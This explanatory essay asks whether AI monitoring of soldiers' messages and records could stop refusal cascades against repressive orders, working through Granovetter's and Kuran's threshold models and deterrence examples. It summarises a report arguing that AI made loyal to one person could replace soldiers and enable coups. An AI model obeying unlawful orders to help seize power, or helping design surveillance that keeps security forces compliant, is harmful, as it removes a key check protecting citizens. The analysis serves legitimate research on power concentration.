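# Preference falsification, refusal cascades and AI monitoring of security forces

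## Mass refusal by security forces and the three ways monitoring could stop it

Mass refusal happens when so many soldiers or police officers refuse an order that their government can no longer rely on them. Suppose a commander orders a hundred soldiers to clear a square of unarmed protesters. Seventy of them think the order is wrong, and each of the seventy would stay in the truck if most of the others did. None of them knows this about the rest, because a soldier who complains about orders can lose his career or worse, so all hundred clear the square. On another day, with the same soldiers and the same opinions, two men near the tailgate sit still, the men beside them notice, and within a few minutes the commander has nobody to send.

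Political scientists have long studied mass refusal by security forces, mostly by looking at uprisings in which an army or a police force stopped obeying. A newer question is whether AI could prevent it. A government could use software to read its troops' messages, sort their location records and compare their personnel files in bulk. This monitoring might let commanders remove the soldiers who would refuse first, make those soldiers too afraid to refuse, or keep the rest from learning how many of them also want to refuse.

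### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

Rulers need other people's work for nearly everything that keeps them in power. Soldiers and police apply the force, officials run the prisons and tax offices, and everyone else keeps the economy going. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, the AI company Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that this need acted as a natural check. Tom Davidson, who researches AI and seizures of power, gave Ghana as an example in his interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said that dissatisfaction after a military coup there was so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government.

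Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan analyzed 80 nonviolent campaigns and found that major defections raised a campaign's likelihood of success by nearly 60 percent (cited in Nennstiel's 2025 research review, *Interacting with Security Forces*). That figure probably overstates the effect of defections, because soldiers dislike fighting on the losing side and so are more likely to defect when a campaign is already winning. Nennstiel rejects the stronger claim that nonviolent campaigns cannot win without defections, since some have.

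*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on human soldiers altogether. Today a plotter has to win soldiers over and keep their allegiance. AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots and drones could do the soldiers' work instead, and its designers could make it loyal to a single person. A ruler with such a force would no longer face what the report calls a "crucial check on power", the human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders. The report makes the same argument about government offices, where loyal software would replace officials who now use their discretion, refuse, or blow the whistle. A ruler would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

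The Forethought researchers expect armies to scrutinize machines for loyalty to one man, but they give reasons why that scrutiny could fail. A head of state who is formally commander in chief has a respectable reason to demand that military systems obey him. Engineers would struggle to specify what a system should do when an order conflicts with the law, and a war could cut testing short. Still, the argument assumes AI that the researchers described in April 2025 as far beyond anything that then existed, and its military version assumes that armies deploy that AI widely. It also depends on how the machines are designed. Machines that refused unlawful orders would preserve the check that soldiers' refusal provides, which is what Anthropic has in mind when it asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires.

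Monitoring soldiers is technically much easier than replacing them, because it requires software that can process records, not machines that can hold a street. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also treats the two separately. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI lists fully autonomous weapon swarms and AI-powered mass surveillance as separate tools of oppression. A ruler who monitors soldiers instead of replacing them still depends on people who may object to their orders, and is betting that they will not act on those objections.

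Replacing personnel with machines affects how much monitoring has to achieve, because each unit replaced reduces the number of people whose obedience the ruler needs. Davidson described to Filan how a plotter with a tenth of the military could succeed if the rest stood aside. In that situation, refusal by half the force might not change the outcome, provided the refusers merely stayed in barracks. An assessor therefore has to estimate how many willing people a ruler needs before asking whether monitoring could keep that many obedient.

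### Refusal, mutiny, defection and coup

Refusal means not carrying out an order, whether openly or by delay, absence or pretended failure. Quiet refusal is disguised as illness, delay, incompetence or misunderstanding, as when a driver takes a wrong turn on purpose or a lieutenant pretends the radio is broken. Some South Korean troops refused in this way during the short-lived martial law of December 2024, by moving with obvious slowness. Defection goes further and means leaving the ruler's side altogether, by deserting or joining the opposition.

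Jaclyn Johnson defines a mutiny as collective insubordination against lawful authority by troops who do not seek executive power (reproduced in the blog post *Military mutinies and defections*, 2024). Mutineers want something from the government, such as better pay, new commanders or fewer orders to repress civilians, and they normally stay in the army to get it. In a military coup, officers seize the government by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state strips away the courts, legislature and other limits on his power.

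Disobedience is not always disloyal. Eric Hundman's typology, discussed in Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy Part II*, distinguishes defiance, refinement of an order, grudging obedience and exit. An officer who refines a bad order may be serving the army well. A monitoring system that flags every departure from instructions would therefore catch much besides refusal.

Much of the literature on disloyal armies is about coups, and its findings may not apply to refusal. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls the similarity between coups and defections superficial. Plotters must organise a coup and aim it at the centre of power, while a single soldier can defect from a remote post. Defectors also need an opposition to join, which plotters do not. Plotters generally want to preserve the army and their own rank in it, whereas defectors leave. Refusal differs even more from a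 coup, because a soldier who refuses an order may not want the government to fall and may only be unwilling to carry out that order.

The difference matters because protection against coups can make refusal more likely. Rulers who fear coups split their forces into rival commands, so that they can send one against another. They also rotate senior officers and promote people on the strength of family, religion or ethnicity. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found defection likelier under rulers who had used a broad set of such measures. Her explanation, as Dworschak reports it, is that splitting the forces breeds grievances and gets in the way of effective monitoring. Evidence that some form of surveillance prevents coups would thus leave open whether it prevents refusal. (Splitting is not always harmful. Dworschak's own analysis found less defection where governments divided their forces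 to specialise in different tasks, which he attributes partly to such forces being better able to defeat an uprising.)

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that the same army can either overthrow a ruler or decline to defend him against an uprising. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the old one. Generals can decide among themselves to refuse, in which case monitoring the ranks would not prevent it.

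*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) separates defection into distinct forms and compares them across violent and nonviolent campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns made shirking, withdrawal of support, and open criticism of the regime or support for its opponents more likely. Desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns. Shirking is close to quiet refusal, so for an assessor concerned with orders against peaceful crowds, the relevant evidence is about the least visible forms of disloyalty, which are presumably also the hardest to count. The dataset introduced in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) ends in 2013, well before the AI systems now in question.

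### Private opinions and public obedience

The seventy soldiers who cleared the square were doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Because of social or political pressure, they showed a preference in public that differed from their private one. When many people do this, everyone overestimates the ruler's support, including the people who privately oppose him. This is one answer to Dahl's puzzle of why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly in the face of nonviolent protest.

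People who privately object to an order differ in how many others must refuse it before they will. That number or share is a person's threshold, an idea that the sociologist Mark Granovetter turned into a model of crowds. First refusers have thresholds so low that they refuse when nobody, or almost nobody, else has. Their refusal may start a refusal cascade, in which it meets the threshold of another person in the truck, whose refusal meets someone else's, and so on. The cascade stops early if the refusals so far don't meet the threshold of anyone still complying.

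A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If each soldier finds the same leaflet in his own locker, they may all read it, but none can be sure that the others have. If a sergeant instead reads it aloud on parade, every soldier can see that the others heard it too.

Davidson gave Filan an example of what happens without common knowledge, drawn from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's work on coups. A plotter calls the senior commanders into one room and announces that all of them have already agreed to back him, though only some have. Nobody objects, and each takes the others' silence for consent. A majority can therefore dislike a new ruler and still obey him, because speaking up is dangerous and silence is the only evidence anyone has of what the others think. The same uncertainty keeps the company in the square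 obedient to the existing ruler.

### Removal, deterrence or isolation

Monitoring could prevent a refusal cascade through any of three mechanisms, and an assessor needs to work out which one would be responsible because each calls for different evidence.

Removal means using monitoring to find disloyal individuals and take them out of the force. The security service notices something in the messages of the two men by the tailgate and posts them to a supply depot a month before the order comes. The soldiers need not know that anyone is watching. The relevant measure is detection accuracy, starting with the hit rate, which is the probability that monitoring identifies a person who refuses or plans to. A high hit rate can be misleading, though. In a force of 10,000 with 200 potential first refusers, a system with a hit rate of 90 percent finds 180 of them and misses 20. If it also wrongly flags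 5 percent of the other 9,800, the ruler has 490 more soldiers to investigate or dismiss. Whether the missing 20 matter depends on where they serve and on the thresholds of the people around them. They may achieve nothing if they are scattered over twenty bases, but could be enough to start a cascade if they are all in one battalion. Detection is also difficult because the system's information about soldiers comes largely from behaviour that they falsify.

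Monitoring can deter first refusers without removing anyone from the force, if the people who would start a cascade expect the authorities to identify and punish them. Its effect depends on how likely soldiers think they are to be caught, and on how harsh and quick they expect the punishment to be. A mediocre system with a fearsome reputation might therefore succeed where an excellent secret one would not. An assessor would want to know what soldiers believe, since the system's laboratory accuracy would be a poor guide to this. Deterrence also weakens as more people refuse, because each refuser's risk of punishment falls. A court martial can deal with two soldiers who stayed in the truck, but seventy are much harder to punish. AI might make it easy to identify all of them, but it would not provide replacements by the evening.

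Isolation keeps soldiers from learning that others would also refuse, so common knowledge never forms. Suppose the company believes that software reads every chat group. The soldiers stop complaining to one another, and each of the seventy goes on thinking that he belongs to a small minority. The software may never catch anybody, because the soldiers have stopped talking, so its hit rate hardly matters. Researchers should instead measure the gap between the share of soldiers who would refuse and the share that soldiers think would refuse, and whether soldiers have anywhere to talk unheard. A legislature worried about this mechanism would gain little from rules on algorithmic accuracy and more from protecting private conversation. Isolation may also be brittle, since two men sitting still in full view of the company can undo the effect of months of silence.

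One monitoring system could work by removal, deterrence and isolation at once, and the fear that deters a soldier from refusing may also stop him from talking. But the three mechanisms have different practical implications. Suppose an audit finds that a system misses four in ten of the soldiers who would refuse. If the system works by removal, that is a serious defect, and much of the old check on the ruler survives. If it works by deterrence, the finding matters only once the soldiers hear about it and believe it. If it works by isolation, the soldiers could read the whole audit and still not know what the others would do.

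## Working out how refusal spreads without monitoring

Monitoring can only stop a refusal cascade that would otherwise have happened, so an assessor first needs to understand why some refusals spread and others end in a few arrests. The standard account comes from a sociologist's work on riots and an economist's work on revolutions. Neither was mainly about armies, so the models need some adjustment before they fit a unit under orders.

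### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others join. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so someone who would never break a window alone may do it as the fortieth rioter. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before he expects to gain more than he loses by joining. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. One may hate the government but fear prison, while the other cares little about either.

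The model starts from the distribution of thresholds, meaning how many people have each one. Write F(x) for the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) for the share who have joined by time t. The rule is then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If a share r of people refuse in one period, the share who refuse in the next is F(r), the share whose thresholds are r or less. If 60 percent of a company has refused, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will refuse in the next period. The process reaches equilibrium when F(r) = r, because no one still holding back has a threshold of r or less.

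Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. Everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot stops at one person, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

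A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does, and this applies to soldiers too. A company that cleared the square may have been one man short of mass refusal, and a company that refused may include few soldiers who would have refused alone.

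The result also holds for a less contrived crowd. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it rose towards 12.2, the equilibrium number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just past 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. A survey that reported only the average soldier's attitude would therefore miss what matters, which is how many soldiers have low thresholds and whether there are gaps above them.

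Chance also affects whether refusal spreads. Suppose that thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 percent or so will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so only one person riots. More than half of the crowds thus produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly mirrored the city. Armies do not post soldiers at random, but a personnel office that knows nothing about thresholds may distribute them almost randomly across battalions. One battalion's obedience is then weak evidence about whether another will obey.

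### Kuran's account of hidden opposition

Granovetter deliberately did not ask how people form the preferences behind their thresholds. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, did not explain those preferences either, but he showed how hiding them produces a threshold. He places every political position on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. Each person has a private preference, x, which he would express in a secret ballot, and a public one, which depends on how other people reward or punish him for it and on how much he values his integrity. The reward for joining a camp grows with the size of that camp, while the loss of integrity grows as his public preference moves further from his private one.

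If he expects a share S of the population to side publicly with the opposition, his two options are worth:

- siding with the government: G(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- siding with the opposition: H(S) + N(x)

G and H stand for the rewards that each camp offers, and N for the value of integrity. As S rises, the opposition becomes more attractive and the government less so. His threshold is the value of S at which he switches, and it is lower the more he privately favours the opposition. For example, if each camp's reward equals its share of support, and the value of integrity equals how closely his public position matches his private one, he switches when S exceeds 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 needs to expect only a little over 10 percent of the population to oppose the government, while someone at 0.3 needs to expect over 70 percent. Punishment reduces the reward for belonging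 to a small opposition.

Kuran left out any benefit a person might get from the change of government itself. One person's choice has almost no effect on whether the government falls, so each person treats the outcome as given and thinks about his own position. This assumption is reasonable for a citizen in a country of millions, but less so for a soldier in a truck of twelve, who may correctly think that his refusal will decide whether anyone shoots.

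Granovetter's rioters respond to how many people they see joining, while Kuran's citizens respond to how many they expect to join. In Kuran's version, a rumour, a speech or a foreign broadcast can therefore start a cascade before anyone has visibly acted.

When Kuran applied the theory to the East European revolutions of 1989, he illustrated it with a society of ten people. Their thresholds, in percent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, which makes the opposition 10 percent of the population. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so it stays at 10 percent. Then an unpleasant encounter with officials lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. She joins, the opposition reaches 20 percent, the third person joins, and so on until only the tenth person still supports the government.

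In the last two rows of the table, Kuran changes the third person's threshold to 30, and the same unpleasant encounter then adds only one member to the opposition.

| Thresholds of the ten people (percent) | Opponents at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| 0, 20, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

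Before the encounter, the two societies look the same from outside, each with one open dissident and nine apparent loyalists. Even an informer who accurately reported the second person's grievance would not know whether it mattered, because that depends on the third person.

### Why collapse surprises both sides

Societies with no public opposition can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to revolution. Kuran's 1989 paper compared several imaginary societies, four of which begin this way. In the most stable of the four, no change in expectations could start a revolution, because too few people privately favour one. In another, private opinion has moved against the government, and the opposition would grow to 80 percent if people came to expect more than half the population to support it. In a third, the rewards for loyalty have also weakened relative to those for opposition, and the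 opposition would grow to include everyone if people came to expect just over 20 percent support.

Kuran's measure of "revolutionary potential" runs from 0 to 1 and combines the size of the potential change with the size of the jump needed to start it. These three societies score 0, 0.3 and 0.8, and the fourth, where private opinion has moved further against the government, scores 0.85. Calculating the score requires knowing private preferences, which people hide most carefully where the score is high.

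Opponents are no better informed than rulers. Kuran's main evidence is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left, the CIA studied Iran and found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly promising that the monarchy would collapse, but he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December his aides were looking for a country that would admit him when his French visa ran out the following April.

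The February 1917 revolution in Russia bears more directly on soldiers. Observers knew the troops had grievances, but both supporters and opponents of the Tsar thought the army would protect him. The regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and the Tsar's commanders had mostly replaced them with less trained recruits whose mood was closer to that of civilians. Those units fell apart when they met the crowds. In Kuran's terms, the soldiers' earlier obedience had been a public preference, and nobody had good information about their private preferences.

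These cases fit the theory, but Kuran looked only at revolutions that surprised people, so they can't show how often apparent loyalty conceals a readiness to revolt and how often it is real. Much of the evidence about private opinion also comes from after the old regime had fallen, when, as Kuran warned, people who had served it had good reason to say they had done so only out of fear.

### Applying the models to a unit under orders

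Most people can stay away from a riot without anyone noticing, but a soldier who has received an order must obey or refuse, usually within minutes and in front of a superior who knows his name. Thresholds are therefore probably higher in a unit than in a crowd of strangers with the same opinions. Granovetter also insisted that a person's threshold depends on the situation. An assessor could infer little about a soldier's threshold for refusing to fire from his threshold for refusing to guard a bridge, and almost nothing about either from a year of obedience to routine orders.

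Hierarchy makes some refusals more influential than others. Kuran gave each person a weight in public opinion, and remarked that a lieutenant stationed in the capital must have more weight than a peasant in an isolated region. Inside a platoon the differences are even larger. If a respected sergeant refuses, soldiers who would have ignored several privates may follow him. An officer who passes on an order without enthusiasm can lower soldiers' thresholds for refusing without refusing anything himself. Hierarchy also allows a commander to interrupt the spread of refusal, for instance by sending wavering soldiers back to barracks or repeating the order to one man at a time.

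Drill is meant to make soldiers obey regardless of what others do. The more it succeeds, the less useful the threshold model becomes. Granovetter regarded the model as in effect falsified wherever most people have a threshold of either 0 or 100 percent, because people are then not responding to one another. He borrowed Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, each reacting to the rain rather than to the others. A company might refuse in the same way if an order appalled every soldier separately. This would look like a very fast cascade, but removing the two boldest men beforehand would hardly have affected it.

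Soldiers also know each other, and people pay more attention to friends than to strangers. Granovetter gave the example of a man with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined a riot. If he counts everyone equally, he does not join. But if he counts friends twice, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are among the 48, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5 percent, and joins.

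In a military unit the local effect can be stronger, because a soldier may see only his own squad. Suppose a company has ten squads of ten, and six men in one squad refuse. Only 6 percent of the company has refused, but each of the other four men in that squad sees six of his nine squadmates, or two thirds, refusing. If those four have thresholds of 50 percent and watch only their own squad, the whole squad refuses. The men in the next truck can't see this, so they count no refusals and drive on. Close comradeship can therefore help refusal spread through a squad but make it hard to spread further, unless news travels between squads or an outsider carries it. Khomeini tried to be such an outsider by telling his followers that the Shah's soldiers were the demonstrators' brothers and urging them not to attack the troops, even if the troops fired.

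Small numbers also make outcomes erratic. In a ten-man squad, one refusal is a tenth of the group, and the lack of one soldier with the right threshold may stop refusal from spreading.

Quiet refusal weakens the process further. Granovetter noted that people may conceal a choice they have made, so many thresholds may have been met without anyone knowing. If a driver refuses by pretending to be lost, the driver behind him may believe it and not count him as a refuser. Quiet refusal can leave a commander without the troops he needs, but it does little to encourage others to refuse unless they can recognise it. Whether they do depends on what soldiers know about each other, including what each knows that the others know.

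### When people refuse at random

In Granovetter's model a person with a threshold of 25 percent never joins at 24 percent and always joins at 25. Real soldiers are less exact. One misjudges how many have refused, another is drunk, and a third has just had a letter from home. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested whether such irregularities change the results. In their simulations the probability that a person participates in a given period is:

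p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of participation, both in percent. When the two are equal, the person has a 50 percent chance of acting. A person with a threshold of 25 has about a 0.7 percent chance of acting when nobody else has. People can also drop out, which Granovetter's simple version does not allow.

Macy and Evtushenko found that noise made collective behaviour easier to predict in simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds followed Granovetter's bell curve, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed, depending on who happened to be in the group. With noise, participation rose to 100 percent within 25 periods in practically every run, because sooner or later somebody acted before his threshold was met and carried the cascade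 across the gap where it would otherwise have stopped.

In groups of 1,000 with the same proportions, cascades reached everyone within about ten periods. Groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before, because they had wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might act out of turn. Macy and Evtushenko also found that a chance action sometimes set off a full cascade in groups that had too few first refusers to start one under exact thresholds. They call this spontaneous instigation. In their simulations, noise never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

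This is a problem for a ruler who relies on removing unreliable soldiers. Even if his security service finds every soldier with a threshold of zero and posts them all to the supply depot, someone with a threshold of 10 or 20 may still refuse on a bad day if the force is large enough, and there would be little sign of it in his record beforehand.

But the simulations probably overstate the danger. In them, everyone sees the whole group's behaviour and can choose again in each period, and a person who acts by mistake can withdraw without penalty. A soldier cannot easily take back a refusal. An operation may be over within an hour, and nobody knows how many of the model's periods that represents. Drill presumably also reduces the noise, though it may not eliminate it. Squads and platoons, where soldiers can see each other, are closer in size to the simulated groups of ten than to those of 1,000.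 Random refusal therefore threatens a ruler most when many units face the same order over several days and hear about one another.

### Can anyone test a threshold model?

A sceptic can object that no outcome could count against this theory, because nobody observed the thresholds beforehand. If a company refuses, its thresholds must have been low and closely spaced. If it obeys, they must have been high, or there was a gap between them. If the company next door behaves differently, a defender can attribute the difference to chance in which soldiers each company got.

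Adding networks gives the theorist still more freedom. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) points out that a network model is an input to the theory, not a result of the simulations. Kuran's version has a further defence because he expects revolutions to keep surprising people, as he argues in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). A failed forecast then seems to confirm the theory.

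Kuran's work also supports the sceptic in one respect. He argued that historians make revolutions look inevitable because, once they know the outcome, they more easily notice and remember the evidence that points towards it. Historians who believe in preference falsification could make the same mistake, because after any collapse they will find people who say they had hated the regime for years.

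Granovetter accepted part of this criticism in advance. He wrote that thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act because they are dispositions. Researchers can infer each person's threshold from the order in which people joined, but he called this procedure tautological when used alone. He compared the problem to economics, where almost nobody observes a consumer's whole demand curve but the theory still makes usable predictions about prices.

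Threshold models can be tested by estimating thresholds in some places and using them to predict behaviour in others. David Dozier did this in a 1977 doctoral thesis that Granovetter describes. Dozier had records from 23 Korean villages showing the month in which each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He estimated how thresholds related to the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then used those estimates to predict the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those from ordinary methods that ignore thresholds. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics must have been measured after the adoptions they were supposed to predict.

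Other evidence is weaker. Kuran cited a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. That counts against theories in which misery leads directly to revolt, but it fits many theories besides Kuran's. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer experiments designed to test Kuran's model. Such experiments can show whether his assumptions produce cascades that are possible but rare, but not that soldiers behave as the simulated people do.

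The charge is therefore fair against anyone who explains a single army's collapse by its thresholds, but not against the model in general. It should also make an assessor suspicious of confident statements about a particular force. Dozier could estimate thresholds because hundreds of women had already made the choice at recorded times. A force that has never refused a serious order has no such record. In one that has, the refusals may have come within minutes of each other, with nobody recording the sequence. A government that credits its monitoring system with preventing a cascade has to show that the thresholds would have allowed one. Years without a cascade don't show this, because they are also what we would expect if the thresholds ruled one out.

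## Adding punishment of the first refusers

Thresholds depend partly on fear, and a government can increase that fear by punishing people who refuse. Even a state that can punish only a few people can keep many obedient if they believe it will punish whoever refuses first.

### Why a few punishments can be enough

Punishment is scarce, costly and painful, so the best way to enforce a rule is to deter people with as little of it as possible. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue from this premise that raising each offender's risk of punishment can reduce the total number of punishments. If people are easy enough to deter, the higher risk moves the group from a stable state with many offences to a stable state with few.

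Kleiman illustrated the idea on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, with a teacher, Ms. Jones. When Johnnie throws a spitball, she is breaking up a fight between two other children while six more misbehave. She has no time to rebuke him, so the class learns that it can get away with almost anything. If the class had been quiet, she would have rebuked him at once and it would have stayed quiet. The same teacher and children can end up with a quiet or an unruly class, depending on accidents at the start of the lesson.

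Kleiman and Kilmer also found that it takes less punishment to tip a group into obeying when the punishment is concentrated on particular people than when it is random, especially after a warning. Suppose two soldiers, Adam and Ben, both want to refuse an order. Each would gain 60 from refusing and lose 100 from being punished, and their sergeant can punish only one of them. If he picks at random when both refuse, each expects to lose 50, which is less than 60, so both refuse. Now the sergeant announces that if both refuse, he will punish Adam. Adam expects to lose 100, so he obeys. Ben realises that he would be refusing alone and the sergeant would be free to punish him, so he obeys too. The sergeant doesn't have to punish anyone, as long as both men believe that he would.

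### A hundred soldiers and five punishments

A larger example shows how sharply the outcome can change. All 100 soldiers in a unit dislike an order, with aversions running from 1 to 100 and one soldier at each value. Every soldier's aversion to being punished is 100 on the same scale. The state identifies each refuser with probability q, the hit rate, and can punish at most five people. Soldiers decide one at a time, starting with the most averse, and each sees how many have already refused.

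If n people refuse, counting himself, a soldier's expected punishment is:

100 × q × min(1, 5/n)

He refuses if his aversion is at least that large. The last term is the chance that the state has the capacity to punish him. It equals 1 with five or fewer refusers, then falls to a half at ten and a twentieth at a hundred, so there is safety in numbers.

At a hit rate of 0.97, each of the first five refusers faces an expected punishment of 97. The four soldiers with aversions of 100, 99, 98 and 97 refuse. The next soldier has an aversion of 96, so he obeys. Everyone after him has a lower aversion and would face the same expected punishment, so no one else refuses.

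At a hit rate of 0.96, the soldier with an aversion of 96 faces an expected punishment of exactly 96 and refuses. The next soldier has an aversion of 95. He would be the sixth refuser, so his expected punishment is only 80, and he refuses too. The tenth refuser faces 48 and the fiftieth faces less than 10. Refusal stops only after 96 soldiers have refused. At a hit rate of 0.20, the first refuser faces 20 and all 100 soldiers refuse, with the last one's aversion exactly equal to his expected punishment.

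Raising the hit rate from 20 to 96 percent therefore keeps four more soldiers obedient, and raising it to 97 percent keeps another 92. Monitoring that catches very few people can deter nearly everyone, but only when it pushes the unit past its tipping point. The number of punishments does not show whether a unit is past that point, because the state punishes about four people on average at 97 percent, where the unit holds, and about five at 96 percent, where it collapses.

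The tipping point depends on the penalty and the number of people the state can punish, as well as on the hit rate. If the penalty were 200 instead of 100, the unit would hold at any hit rate above 0.48. If the state could punish ten people instead of five, the unit would hold above 0.91. In this example, doubling the penalty makes up for poor detection far better than doubling the number of people the state can punish.

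### Removing the boldest soldiers instead

Suppose the security service secretly transfers the four most averse soldiers to other units before the order comes. Secrecy isolates the effect of removing them, because a public purge would also frighten the soldiers who stayed. The table shows how many soldiers refuse with and without the removal.

| Hit rate | Refusers among all 100 | Refusers among the remaining 96 |
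|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.90 | 96 | 92 |
| 0.93 | 96 | 4 |
| 0.96 | 96 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 4 | 0 |

At 0.96, removal works very well. The soldier with an aversion of 96 refuses alone, and refusal doesn't spread because the next soldier faces the same risk with slightly less reason to take it. Removing any one of the five most averse soldiers would have stopped refusal at four. At 0.20, removing four soldiers has almost no effect, because even the seventieth most averse soldier is willing to refuse first. The security service would have to remove 77 of the 100 soldiers to stop refusal from spreading.

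The effects of removal and deterrence therefore depend on each other. Removing four people lowers the tipping point from 0.96 to 0.92, which helps a ruler whose soldiers already expect punishment but is nearly useless to one whose soldiers don't. An audit that measured only how many of the boldest soldiers a system had found would not show which situation a ruler was in.

### What the example assumes

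The result depends heavily on the even spread of aversions. If the soldier with an aversion of 96 had one of 95 instead, only four people would refuse at a hit rate of 0.96. Granovetter's result that one missing rioter can stop a riot from spreading also holds here, with a penalty added.

The order of decisions matters too. If the least averse soldiers chose first and could not change their minds, 95 of them would already have obeyed by the time the boldest five refused. The example also assumes that every soldier knows how many others have refused, which soldiers in separate trucks would not, and it leaves out the case where everyone must choose at the same moment. It further assumes that no one is falsely accused and that seeing the police arrest a popular sergeant would not make anyone more averse to the order.

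The formula treats identification and room for punishment as separate conditions. If the state instead identified as many refusers as it could and then punished five of them, a refuser in a large crowd would face a slightly higher risk of punishment, and at 0.96, refusal would stop at 95 people instead of 96. The tipping point would not change, because it depends on what happens while there are five refusers or fewer.

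The example also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. At a hit rate of 0.97, one soldier who refused by accident would become the fifth refuser, the next would face an expected punishment of about 81, and the cascade would run. At a hit rate of 1, it would take four such accidents. A ruler just past the tipping point is therefore much less secure than the table suggests, particularly since Macy and Evtushenko found that chance actions often carry a cascade across a gap.

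The soldiers also don't look ahead. If they did, the result at a hit rate of 0.97 would not hold. The soldier with an aversion of 96 could work out that if he became the fifth refuser, the sixth would join, and then nearly everyone else. There would be 95 refusers by the time the state punished anyone, so his own risk of punishment would be about 5 percent and he would refuse. The same reasoning holds even at a hit rate of 100 percent.

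The state can prevent this by punishing people in the order in which they refused. The soldier would then be fifth in the queue however many refuse after him. His expected punishment stays at 97, so he obeys. The four men ahead of him use up four of the state's five punishments, and the threat of the remaining one keeps 96 soldiers obedient.

### Hiding who signed first

To punish people in order, the state has to know the order, and sailors found a way to hide it. Leeson, in *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* (2010), describes the position of crews on British merchant ships in the early eighteenth century. Captains had almost unlimited authority at sea, and some starved, cheated or beat their men. An average ship of 200 tons carried only 13 to 17 people including the officers, so one man's help could decide whether a mutiny succeeded. In Leeson's model, a sailor joins a mutiny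 that the rest of the crew has joined if:

ρᵢ ≥ (1 − ρ)φ / α

Here ρ is the chance that a mutiny by the whole crew succeeds, ρᵢ is how much of that chance depends on the crew member deciding whether to join, φ is what he loses if it fails, and α is what he gains by getting rid of the captain. If the whole crew has an 80 percent chance, and he would lose as much from failure as he would gain from success, he joins when his help adds at least 20 percentage points. One person could plausibly add that much in a crew of 15 but could not in a crowd of thousands.

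Persuading sailors to follow was thus manageable, but someone still had to lead. If a mutiny failed, the leader received most of the punishment, while the men who followed him were largely safe. Everyone who wanted a mutiny preferred to follow rather than lead, so nobody started one. Leeson calls this the first-mover problem.

Sailors responded with the round robin, a petition with the signatures arranged in a circle. A history of the term, *round robin* (2023), reproduces one from about 1627, in which 76 sailors told a captain in King Charles I's fleet, in verse, that they would not raise anchor until they had their pay and the ship had fresh provisions. According to Charles Johnson's *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), sailors signed this way so that the government could not mark anyone out as the "principal Rogue among them". Mutiny was a hanging offence (The Phrase Finder, *round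 robin*).

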